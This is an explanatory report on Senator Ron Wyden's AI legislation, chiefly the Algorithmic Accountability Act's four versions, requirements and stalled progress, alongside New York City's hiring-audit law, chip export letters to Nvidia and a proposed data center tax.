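# Senator Ron Wyden's AI legislation, from the Algorithmic Accountability Act onward

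## Who is Ron Wyden, and what has happened to the Algorithmic Accountability Act?

Ron Wyden is a Democratic US senator from Oregon. He wrote the Algorithmic Accountability Act with Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York. The bill would make large companies assess the automated systems they use in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a mortgage or health care, and on what terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would write and enforce the rules. Wyden has introduced the bill in four successive Congresses, in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. No version has come to a vote, even in committee.

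Wyden entered the House of Representatives in 1981 and moved to the Senate in 1996. He is best known in technology policy for Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which he wrote with Chris Cox, then a Republican representative from California. The law protects services that carry other people's words, so whether it covers chatbots depends on whose words they produce. Wyden has consistently opposed extending it to them. In June 2023 he told an audience that generative AI content should not have the law's protection, according to New America (2023), in *Wyden: Section 230 Doesn't Protect AI-Generated Content*. That September, Wyden and Cox argued in an essay for Fortune (2023) that the law does not protect anyone who creates or develops content, "even in part", and that programs such as ChatGPT create content by definition. Wyden later applied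 the same argument to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after reports that it was producing child sexual abuse material, as Gizmodo recounted in *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*.

Some defenders of Section 230 disagree with Wyden and Cox. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* sides with the lawyer Jess Miers, who argues that the law does cover generative AI. She reasons that a chatbot composes its answer in response to a user's prompt and from material that others wrote, much as a search engine's autocomplete does. Wyden and Cox wrote the law, but their opinion of it does not bind a court. Even if they are right, a company without Section 230's protection is not automatically liable, because someone still has to prove that the output broke the law.

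Most of the rest of Wyden's work on AI comes from his seats on two committees. The Finance Committee handles taxes, trade, Medicare and unemployment insurance. The Intelligence Committee, which he joined in 2001, oversees the spy agencies. Wyden chaired Finance in 2014 and again from 2021 until January 2025, and has since been its ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party. That role is about to change because Democrats won the Senate on November 3, 2026, as PBS News reported in *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). The Senate Democratic Caucus put the new majority at 56 seats in *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

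The day after the election, *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026), from the Oregon broadcaster OPB, described Wyden as poised to become Finance chair. By December 2 he was using the title of incoming chair in a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The majority party formally picks its chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, but seniority has historically counted most, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate* (2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block.

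### How a bill reaches a vote

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills never get past this stage. If the committee approves a bill, the majority leader decides whether and when to bring it to the floor, where opponents can usually require 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The House must pass the same text, or the two chambers must settle their differences, before the president can sign or veto it. Congress Docket's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), a tracking page for that year's Senate version, lists seven steps from introduction to signature, of which the bill reached only the second, referral to committee.

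The committee in question is Commerce, Science, and Transportation, whose responsibilities include the FTC. Wyden does not chair it. A committee's chair controls its hearings, markups and oversight, as Bracy explained in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Chairing Finance gives Wyden that control over taxes and trade, but not over Commerce's calendar.

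The 2019 Senate bill was in the Commerce Committee, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), its entry in the legislative database LegiScan. Some accounts say it stalled in Finance, including *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation* (2022), an article on the University of North Carolina law school's journals site. A related bill, Wyden's much broader Mind Your Own Business Act on consumer privacy (S. 2637), did go to Finance in October 2019. The mix-up matters because Wyden chaired Finance for four years and could have scheduled a markup of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had it been there.

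### Four versions

Examples of the problem the bill describes were well publicized by early 2019. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring tool because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination over how it targeted advertisements. Wyden and Booker introduced S. 1108 on April 10, and Clarke introduced H.R. 2231 in the House the same day.

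In his floor statement accompanying the bill, Wyden (2019), in *Congressional Record Volume 165, Number 62*, cited a "flood of news reports and investigations" about algorithms gone wrong. He argued that algorithms inherit the biases of their designers and their data, and so "can be as discriminatory as the humans they have begun to replace". He said companies were doing far too little to check for this. The bill, he said, was meant to make companies examine the algorithms they used and correct any problems, not to slow adoption of the technology. He expected companies to find many problems, telling the Associated Press in a story carried by the Daily Herald, "I think they're going to be finding a lot."

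The 2019 bill focused on "high-risk" automated decision systems. According to LegiScan's summary, a system was high-risk if it might contribute to inaccuracy, bias or discrimination, helped make decisions about sensitive parts of consumers' lives by evaluating their behavior, used the personal information of a significant number of people, or systematically monitored a large public place. The bill also dealt with privacy. Besides assessing high-risk systems, companies would have had to assess how well their information systems protected personal data. The bill covered data brokers, which trade in information about people who are not their customers. It would not have required companies to publish their assessments.

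The version of February 3, 2022 (S. 3572 and H.R. 6580) was close to a new bill. Its official title no longer mentioned data-protection assessments, and new terms replaced the high-risk test. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a summary from the office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, a cosponsor, defines them. An *automated decision system* is any software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment. A *critical decision* is one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care, or on the cost or terms of those things. An *augmented critical decision process* is any process that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. If a bank's loan officers consult a credit-scoring model, for example, the model is the automated decision system,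 the decision on the loan is the critical decision, and the whole procedure, including the loan officer's part, is the augmented critical decision process.

This was an improvement in drafting because a company would find it much harder to deny that a mortgage is credit than to dispute, under the 2019 wording, whether its software was risky. The rewrite would also require companies to send the FTC a summary report on each assessment, and the FTC would publish some of that information in a public repository. Yvette Clarke's office announced the bill with endorsements from the racial justice group Color Of Change and from Consumer Reports, whose policy analyst Nandita Sampath called it a foundation for finding out whom these technologies affect and how.

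Wyden, Booker and Clarke kept that structure when they reintroduced the bill on September 21, 2023, as S. 2892 and H.R. 5628. The main change was in emphasis. ChatGPT had appeared ten months earlier, and the sponsors now stressed that the bill would cover generative AI whenever companies used it for critical decisions. Their press release headlines changed with the popular terms of the time. In 2019, Wyden's office published *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias In Corporate Algorithms* (2019). The 2022 headline used the phrase "automated decision systems", and Booker's 2023 release, which Insider NJ ran as *Booker, Wyden, Clarke Introduce Bicameral Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, put AI in the title. The 2022 definitions could cover generative AI with little reinterpretation because they depend on what a company does with a result, not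 on whether a chatbot or a spreadsheet formula produced it, as when a company ranks job applicants.

The current Senate version is S. 2164, which Wyden introduced on June 25, 2025 with seven cosponsors, all Democrats: Warren, Booker, Heinrich, Luján, Merkley, Hirono and Schatz (U.S. Congress, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025). Clarke introduced the House version, H.R. 5511, on September 19 with 21 original cosponsors (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Senate bill's official title, like that of the 2022 version, refers to FTC-required assessments of "automated decision systems and augmented critical decision processes", while the House bill's title refers only to "certain algorithms". The difference probably matters little, because a bill's long title creates no duties and both texts cite the same provisions of the US Code.

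At the end of August 2026, neither bill had moved beyond referral to committee, according to LegiScan's page for the House bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Nine more Democrats had by then joined Clarke's bill, for a total of 31 sponsors. The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. If the bills have not become law by then, they will lapse, and Wyden and Clarke would have to introduce a fifth version.

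The Algorithm Accountability Act, S. 3193, has almost the same name as Wyden's bill but no connection to it. Utah Republican John Curtis introduced it in November 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025). It concerns the recommendation algorithms of social media platforms and, like Wyden's bill, went to the Commerce Committee.

### Why it has not passed

The obvious explanation is that Republicans do not support it. In 2019 the Associated Press expected the bill to struggle in the Republican-led Senate, even though scrutiny of the data economy was growing in both parties. No Republicans cosponsored it. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists 31 House cosponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB6580* (2022) lists 40 House sponsors for the 2022 bill, also all Democrats, and The Lobby News' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022)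 counts nine cosponsors for that year's Senate bill, none of them Republican.

But Republican resistance cannot fully explain why the bill has not passed, because it has stalled under every combination of party control in Congress, including when Democrats held both chambers.

| Version | Senate bill | House bill | Senate majority | House majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S. 1108 | H.R. 2231 | Republican | Democratic |
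| 2022 | S. 3572 | H.R. 6580 | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2023 | S. 2892 | H.R. 5628 | Democratic | Republican |
| 2025 | S. 2164 | H.R. 5511 | Republican | Republican |

In 2019, Democrats controlled the House, and Clarke was vice chair of the committee that received the bill. It was referred to the consumer protection subcommittee on April 11 and went no further. In 2022, Democrats controlled both chambers. Clarke's bill reached the same subcommittee in a day and again stalled there, while Wyden's had no recorded action after its referral to the Commerce Committee. The need for 60 votes would have been a serious obstacle on the Senate floor, and a chair who expects a bill to fail there has less reason to hold a markup. Still, no Democratic chair in either chamber held one, though they had the power to do so.

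Committee control therefore explains more than party control does, and it suggests that the bill was a low priority. The bill had forty House sponsors in 2022, when there were roughly 220 Democrats in the House. Cosponsoring takes a member almost no effort, so the count is a rough measure, but it does suggest that many Democrats were content to leave the bill alone. Leaders of the Commerce Committee have also had their own plans. In October 2026 its top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, unveiled a separate framework aimed at "catastrophic" risks from AI, which Law360 covered in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Five of the seven Senate cosponsors of the 2025 version (Schatz, Warren, Booker, Heinrich and Luján) will hold leadership posts in the next Congress, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus, but none of those posts controls what Commerce takes up.

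Industry opposition is a common explanation for the failure of technology bills, and it may well have played a part in this one. This is hard to test because lobbying shows most clearly in amendments and changed votes, and the Act had neither, since no committee took it up. The legislative history is equally consistent with companies having quietly blocked the Act or not having needed to.

There is better evidence that competing privacy bills held the Act back, at least in the House in 2022. That July, five months after Clarke introduced her bill, the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to advance the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan general privacy bill. It would also have required large data holders to assess the effects of their algorithms. The committee was evidently willing to address the subject but chose to do so in a different bill, which never reached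 the House floor either.

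## What would the Act require of companies, and would it work?

The success of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would depend on how thoroughly companies tested their automated decision systems and on what the FTC did with their reports, because the Act would not ban any system or limit how biased one may be.

### Which companies it would cover

The current Senate bill, S. 2164, applies to companies that use automated systems in critical decisions and to companies that supply those systems.

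A company that uses such a system is a covered entity if it meets any one of these tests:

- It averaged more than $50 million in annual gross receipts over the previous three tax years.
- Its equity value is above $250 million.
- It uses identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems.

The Act would also cover any company controlled by one that meets these tests. The threshold for suppliers is much lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, but it applies only if a larger covered company uses the supplier's system or the supplier reasonably expects one to. Companies would remain covered for three years after they stopped qualifying, and the dollar amounts would rise with inflation.

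The bill's list of critical decisions covers education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. The FTC could add others of similar importance by rule. Web hosting, data storage and other "passive computing infrastructure" do not count as automated decision systems.

### What a covered company would have to do

The Act would require a company to assess a new process before deploying it and to keep assessing it for as long as it was in use. If the new process replaced an old one, the company would first have to evaluate the old one, including any harm it was known to cause.

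The company would have to consult its own staff and outsiders such as technical experts and representatives of the people affected. It would record what they recommended, which recommendations it rejected, and why.

The company would then test how well the system performed in trials and in real use. Where it had the information, it would check for differences in performance by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, or by combinations of these. A company that inferred such traits from proxies, such as ZIP codes, would document how. It would also test privacy risks and record where its training data came from, whether people consented to its use, and how well it represented the people the system would be used to assess. The company would keep all this documentation for three years after retiring the system.

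The Act would require a company to assess how far it gives people notice, a way to opt out, and a way to correct or appeal a decision, but it would not require the company to offer any of these.

If a process was likely to cause material harm with legal or similarly significant effects, the company would have to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" the harm in a timely manner. It could leave a harm in place, but would have to document its reasons, including the compelling, nondiscriminatory interest at stake and why it could not serve that interest another way.

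A company would have to submit the summary report to the FTC before deploying a new system, and then every year. The public repository would be searchable but would hold only a small part of each report. The FTC would also publish an annual report on broad trends.

### An example: scoring tenants

Suppose a vendor with $8 million in annual receipts sells software that scores rental applicants. A landlord with $60 million in annual receipts buys it, and the landlord's staff consult the score when they accept or reject applicants.

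The landlord passes the $50 million test. The vendor does not, but it is above $5 million and sells to the landlord, so the bill covers both. The landlord would have to disclose to the vendor that it is a covered entity. If the vendor sold only to small landlords and had no reason to expect larger customers, it would have no obligations under the bill.

| | Vendor | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The scoring tool, including its data and any differences between groups | The whole screening process, including the tool and how staff use the score |
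| Compares with | The tool's performance in trials and in use | The same, plus the screening process it replaced |
| Files with the FTC | A report before selling a new tool, then one a year | A report before using a new process, then one a year |

If the tests show that the tool scores applicants over 65 lower than younger people who pay their rent just as reliably, the vendor would have to identify the problem and assess possible remedies. The duty to attempt a remedy concerns harm from the decision process, so it falls most clearly on the landlord, who could give the score less weight, ask the vendor to correct the tool, or stop using it.

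A 70-year-old rejected by the landlord could look up the landlord's entry in the repository. The entry would show that the landlord uses an automated system in rental decisions, what kinds of metrics the landlord uses to judge its performance and, where possible, where the data came from. It would link to an appeals page if the landlord had one. It would not give the applicant's score or the reason for the rejection, and it would not have to include the test results by age, even though the FTC would have them. The FTC would also decide how much to publish about the tools used within a process, so the applicant might never learn the vendor's name. The bill does not require the landlord to tell applicants about the automated system, so the applicant might not know to check the repository.

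### Timetable and enforcement

The FTC would have two years from enactment to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The agency would then have another 180 days to open the repository to the public. If the Act became law on January 1, 2028, the public might not see an entry until the middle of 2032. That is a long time in AI, although rules about housing or hiring decisions should stay relevant longer than rules about a particular technology.

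Under the bill, the FTC chair would have to appoint at least 50 people to a new Bureau of Technology within two years, and could appoint 25 more to the agency's enforcement division. The bill authorizes the necessary money but does not appropriate it, so Congress would have to provide the funds separately.

A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can seek civil penalties for a knowing violation of such a rule, even a first one, which it usually cannot do for unfair or deceptive conduct in general. State attorneys general and other authorized state officials could also sue on behalf of their residents. The bill leaves state law intact.

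### Objections to the design

Most of what companies learned would stay private. The bill would require a company to give the FTC only a summary report, and the company would not have to publish its full assessment. The FTC could presumably still demand the rest in an investigation, because the bill preserves the agency's other powers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has supported the bill since 2019, nevertheless endorsed the 2025 version for its "important transparency and accountability requirements" (EPIC, 2025). The summary reports would give the FTC a good deal of information, including test results for different groups and any likely harms the company had identified.

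In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst expected the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to keep many companies from examining themselves as fully as lawmakers hope. But he thought assessments could still be worthwhile, because regulators can learn how companies build these systems even from imperfect ones. On this view, the reports to the FTC may be the most valuable part of Wyden's bill, and the private assessments may be the part companies can most easily treat as a formality.

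Another weakness is the phrase "to the extent possible", which qualifies the assessment requirements, the consultation duty and the contents of the summary report. The bill limits this exception by making a company document why it could not meet a requirement and list the failure in its report. The FTC could then see which excuses were common and which companies relied on them. However, the bill itself suggests some acceptable excuses, such as that demographic data is too sensitive to collect. Without that data, a company cannot test for discrimination directly.

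The text also gives individuals no right to sue, so a rejected tenant would depend on the FTC or a state official to act. State enforcement would partly address this, since a state attorney general could sue even if the FTC did not. It would help most in states that have the staff and are willing to bring such cases.

The bill lists credit, health care and education as critical decisions, but it covers only companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, which leaves out many of the institutions that make those decisions. Section 5(a)(2) of the Federal Trade Commission Act excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers, including telephone companies when they provide telephone service. Government agencies are also outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and the FTC's authority over corporations generally extends only to those run for profit, which excludes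 many hospitals and universities.

The gap may be a little narrower than it looks. A supplier falls under the bill if its customer meets the size and use tests, and those tests do not mention FTC jurisdiction. Read literally, the bill would cover a vendor that sold a credit-scoring model to a large bank, but not a bank that built its own model. The FTC would also have to negotiate agreements with other federal agencies on sharing information and enforcing the law.

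The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, has objected that the Act singles out algorithms when human decisions can be just as biased. The current text partly addresses this by requiring companies to evaluate the process that a new system replaces. If the landlord's staff had been rejecting older applicants for years, the assessment should show it. But a landlord that never bought software would have no duty to check, and the extra cost of using software could discourage a company from adopting a fairer method. The objection has merit, but it is a better argument for testing human decisions too than for exempting software.

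Some academic judgments of the bill have been more favorable. Jakob Mökander and coauthors, comparing the 2022 version with the EU's AI Act, called it a pragmatic way to balance the benefits and risks of automated decisions, though with room for improvement. The European law goes further by banning some uses of AI and setting standards that high-risk systems must meet, whereas Wyden's bill mainly prescribes a process.

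### What happened in New York City

New York City already has a law with some of the same features. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a recent independent bias audit. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

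Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and have different obligations because of how they describe their hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

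The published audits center on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

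Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Auditors who used real data could pool it from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit with little or no data about its own hiring.

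Missing data was an even bigger problem. 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example above also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. If they all advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever they could and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of assumption, which they acknowledge is deliberately extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

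Enforcement was also weak. In June 2025 the commissioner of the city's consumer and worker protection department told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department suggests one reason for that. Auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective".

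The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from tougher enforcement. The city has since given the department more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though pricing and subscriptions are also high on Levine's agenda.

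Wyden's bill avoids several of these mistakes. It covers vendors, which usually hold the training data and technical details that employers lack. Companies would file reports with the FTC, which would keep them in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for future laws. The bill would cover a system if its result served as "a basis" for a decision, even if other factors weighed more. The FTC would also get dedicated staff.

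The bill is weaker than the city's law in two respects, since it would not require an independent auditor or make companies publish their results for each group. Missing demographic data would be a problem under the bill too, and a company that wrongly decided it was exempt would be absent from the repository. On this evidence, regulators would probably know much more about automated decisions under the Act than they do now. The Act is much less certain to make those decisions fairer, because that would require the FTC to challenge poor tests and weak mitigation.

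### A bill that would ban discrimination

Yvette Clarke is also the House sponsor of a stronger bill, the AI Civil Rights Act. She and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, according to Representative Jayapal's office in *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). LegisLetter's *H.R. 6356* records that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day.

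The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would forbid companies to offer or use an algorithm that discriminates in important decisions, even unintentionally. If an algorithm affected one group differently, the company would have to show the practice was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory purpose. Even then, the practice would be unlawful if an alternative could serve that purpose with less difference between groups. In the invented case, the landlord would have to justify the lower scores for older applicants or stop using them. Wyden's bill would instead require the landlord to attempt a remedy and explain any failure. The civil rights bill's definitions of developers and deployers have no size threshold, so it would cover small landlords too.

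A developer that found harm plausible would have to hire an independent auditor with no stake in the company and no part in building or using the algorithm. But the developer itself would make the preliminary judgment about whether harm was plausible, which would give it some of the discretion that weakened New York's law. As a safeguard, a developer that found no plausible harm would have to send the FTC a written explanation.

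The bill would also let people appeal an AI-based decision to a human, according to GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025), and it would let individuals sue to enforce it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act*, a campaign page for the bill, argues that companies' internal checks are not enough. It also acknowledges that people often do not know an algorithm has harmed them until it is too late. A rejected tenant who sued would still need evidence of how the scoring tool treated other people. The tests that Wyden's bill requires could provide that evidence if a court ordered the landlord to hand them over.

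## What has Wyden done from the Finance Committee about AI chips, data centers and jobs?

Wyden has used every part of the Finance Committee's jurisdiction, from tariffs to Medicare, to address AI. Much of this work dates from the second half of 2026, when Wyden was in the minority, so it is mainly letters and draft bills.

### Nvidia's chip sales to China

The H200 is a data center chip that Nvidia announced in 2023 for training and running large AI models. In October 2022, the US began requiring licenses for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. Under the October 2023 version of those export controls, a chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A data center chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license, which the government would normally refuse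 for China. The H200 scores about 15,800.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Wyden and Richard Neal, the top Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, described how this worked in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 12, 2026, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026):

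1. A manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chips.
2. Nvidia sends them to the United States for a security review instead of shipping them straight to China.
3. The government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country. On a chip valued at $30,000, that would be $7,500.
4. The Commerce Department grants an export license, and the chips go on to China.

The legal basis for the tariff is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Wyden and Neal argue that Trump reversed the purpose of this law, because the security risk came from where the chips were going, not from their arrival in the United States.

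They also call the arrangement an apparent "unconstitutional export tax". Article I of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and in 1998 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop the government from charging exporters a harbor tax based on the value of their cargo. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, but Trump's January 2026 proclamation exempted chips imported for American data centers, which makes it look much more like a charge for selling to China. The government could answer that it collects the money at import, and that the clause doesn't protect goods made in Taiwan that only pass through the United States. A court may never settle the question, because Nvidia, the company with the clearest right to sue, wanted the sales.

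The administration argues that the sales support American jobs and bring in revenue while Nvidia's newest chips stay off limits. Nvidia has argued that Commerce vets the customers, and that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chipmakers and push Chinese developers away from American technology. The strength of that argument depends on how soon Chinese companies could make enough comparable chips themselves and on how well Commerce vets customers. Wyden and Neal say the vetting was poor. Citing the New York Times, they write that Commerce approved sales to companies with government and military ties, some of which had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

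The November letter opened an investigation after press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but its only request to Lutnick was to preserve records. Members of the minority generally cannot force an agency to hand over documents. The request matters more if the members who made it are about to run the committees.

On December 2 Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the incoming chair of the Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia about its sales through Singapore. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported more than $23 billion in revenue from customers billed there, or 18% of its total, up from about $6.8 billion a year earlier. Less than 2% of its revenue came from products shipped there. In its annual report, which the senators quote in the letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore for invoicing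 and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

One customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's AI chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Federal prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, which press reports have linked to chips diverted to restricted buyers in China. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month. Later that fiscal year, Nvidia began to report revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the revenue table.

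Wyden and Warren ask whether the Megaspeed sales influenced that change. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers' headquarters better show where its revenue comes from. That is plausible, since a billing address in Singapore did little to show who was using the chips. But a customer's headquarters does not show where the chips went either, and the senators want a breakdown by product and final destination. They also ask whether the chips were going to American-owned data centers elsewhere in Asia, which would be a more innocent explanation. They gave Nvidia until December 14 to answer.

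The letters also include questions about tax filings and tariffs because the Finance Committee handles those, while Warren's committee handles export controls. Wyden and Neal proposed no new export rules in November. In December, Wyden and Warren said only that Nvidia's answers would inform their committees' work on export control and tax reporting legislation. Wyden's best-known chip bill, proposed in 2021 with the Idaho Republican Mike Crapo, would have created a 25% tax credit for building semiconductor factories in the United States. Congress enacted a similar credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

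### A tax on data centers

Wyden's plan for data centers would add a new tax and remove some tax breaks. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper released on August 6, 2026, puts hyperscalers' 2026 spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon and Meta. The staff argue that companies spending this much do not need help from the tax code and should help pay to offset the higher energy prices and job losses that the construction boom may bring.

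New data centers would lose three benefits under the white paper:

- Investors could no longer use Opportunity Zone funds, which get tax breaks for investing in mostly low-income areas, to build them.
- Companies could no longer deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it, a rule known as 100% bonus depreciation. They would spread the deduction over several years instead, so they would pay more tax at first and less later.
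- Real estate investment trusts (REITs), which own property and mostly avoid corporate income tax by paying out their profits to shareholders, could no longer count rent from new data centers toward that treatment.

The new tax would take a "low single-digit" percentage of a data center operator's gross receipts (revenue before expenses). It would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house computing departments, and small local operators that don't sell their services to a hyperscaler.

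Most operators, but not the largest companies, would get a discount on the tax for equipment that predates the boom. In the white paper's example, a data center has $1 million of assets that went into service in 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older assets are 20% of the total, so the tax falls by 20%.

Those companies are harder to tax because many run AI services on their own data centers, and a company that does not charge itself for computing has no receipts to tax. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount by adding together a portion of the cost of the data center's buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a typical profit for the technology industry. The company would pay tax on this amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

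Suppose a hyperscaler uses most of a data center for its own chatbot and rents out the rest for $100 million a year. If the center's costs for the year were $450 million and the profit markup were 20%, its minimum receipts would be $540 million. At a 3% rate, the company would owe $16.2 million, instead of the $3 million it would owe on its rental income alone. These figures are invented because the staff did not set a rate or a markup, but they show how much of the tax could depend on this rule.

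The white paper suggests applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets, and to any data center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The second test is meant to keep a hyperscaler from avoiding the rule by renting instead of owning. The paper also covers data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services to American customers. It leaves open how to treat data centers in other countries, a more immediate problem because a company could already move some of its computing abroad.

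The draft bill Wyden released on October 23 kept the basic plan but changed the list of tax breaks. It added research and development tax credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The REIT provision now applies only to certain privately held trusts and to rents from newly acquired data centers, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Democrats Outline Tax Policy Agenda Following Midterm Elections*. This is a significant concession to the industry because many of the best-known data center landlords are publicly traded.

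### Responses to the tax

The Real Estate Roundtable, which lobbies for property owners and investors, had objected to the August plan. In *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), it rejected the idea that Wyden was removing incentives and called the changes "discriminatory tax penalties", because they would exclude data centers from rules that apply to other kinds of investment. That description is fair for the depreciation change, since most business equipment qualifies for the same deduction. It is less convincing for Opportunity Zones, which Congress created to steer money toward poorer areas. The white paper's case for excluding data centers is that they create few long-term jobs there.

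Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the plan but wanted it to go further. It suggested ending the research credits, as the October draft would, and taxing data centers' energy use, with an adjustment for owners that help lower household electricity rates. It also warned that companies might expand old sites to claim the discount for older assets. The white paper's formula would already prevent much of this, because new equipment would shrink the exempt share even at an old site.

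Representative Andrea Salinas, another Oregon Democrat, has proposed an electricity tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million. Her tax would be simpler than Wyden's, because a meter records electricity use whether or not a company charges itself for computing. It would also reward efficiency, but it would not depend on how much money a data center made.

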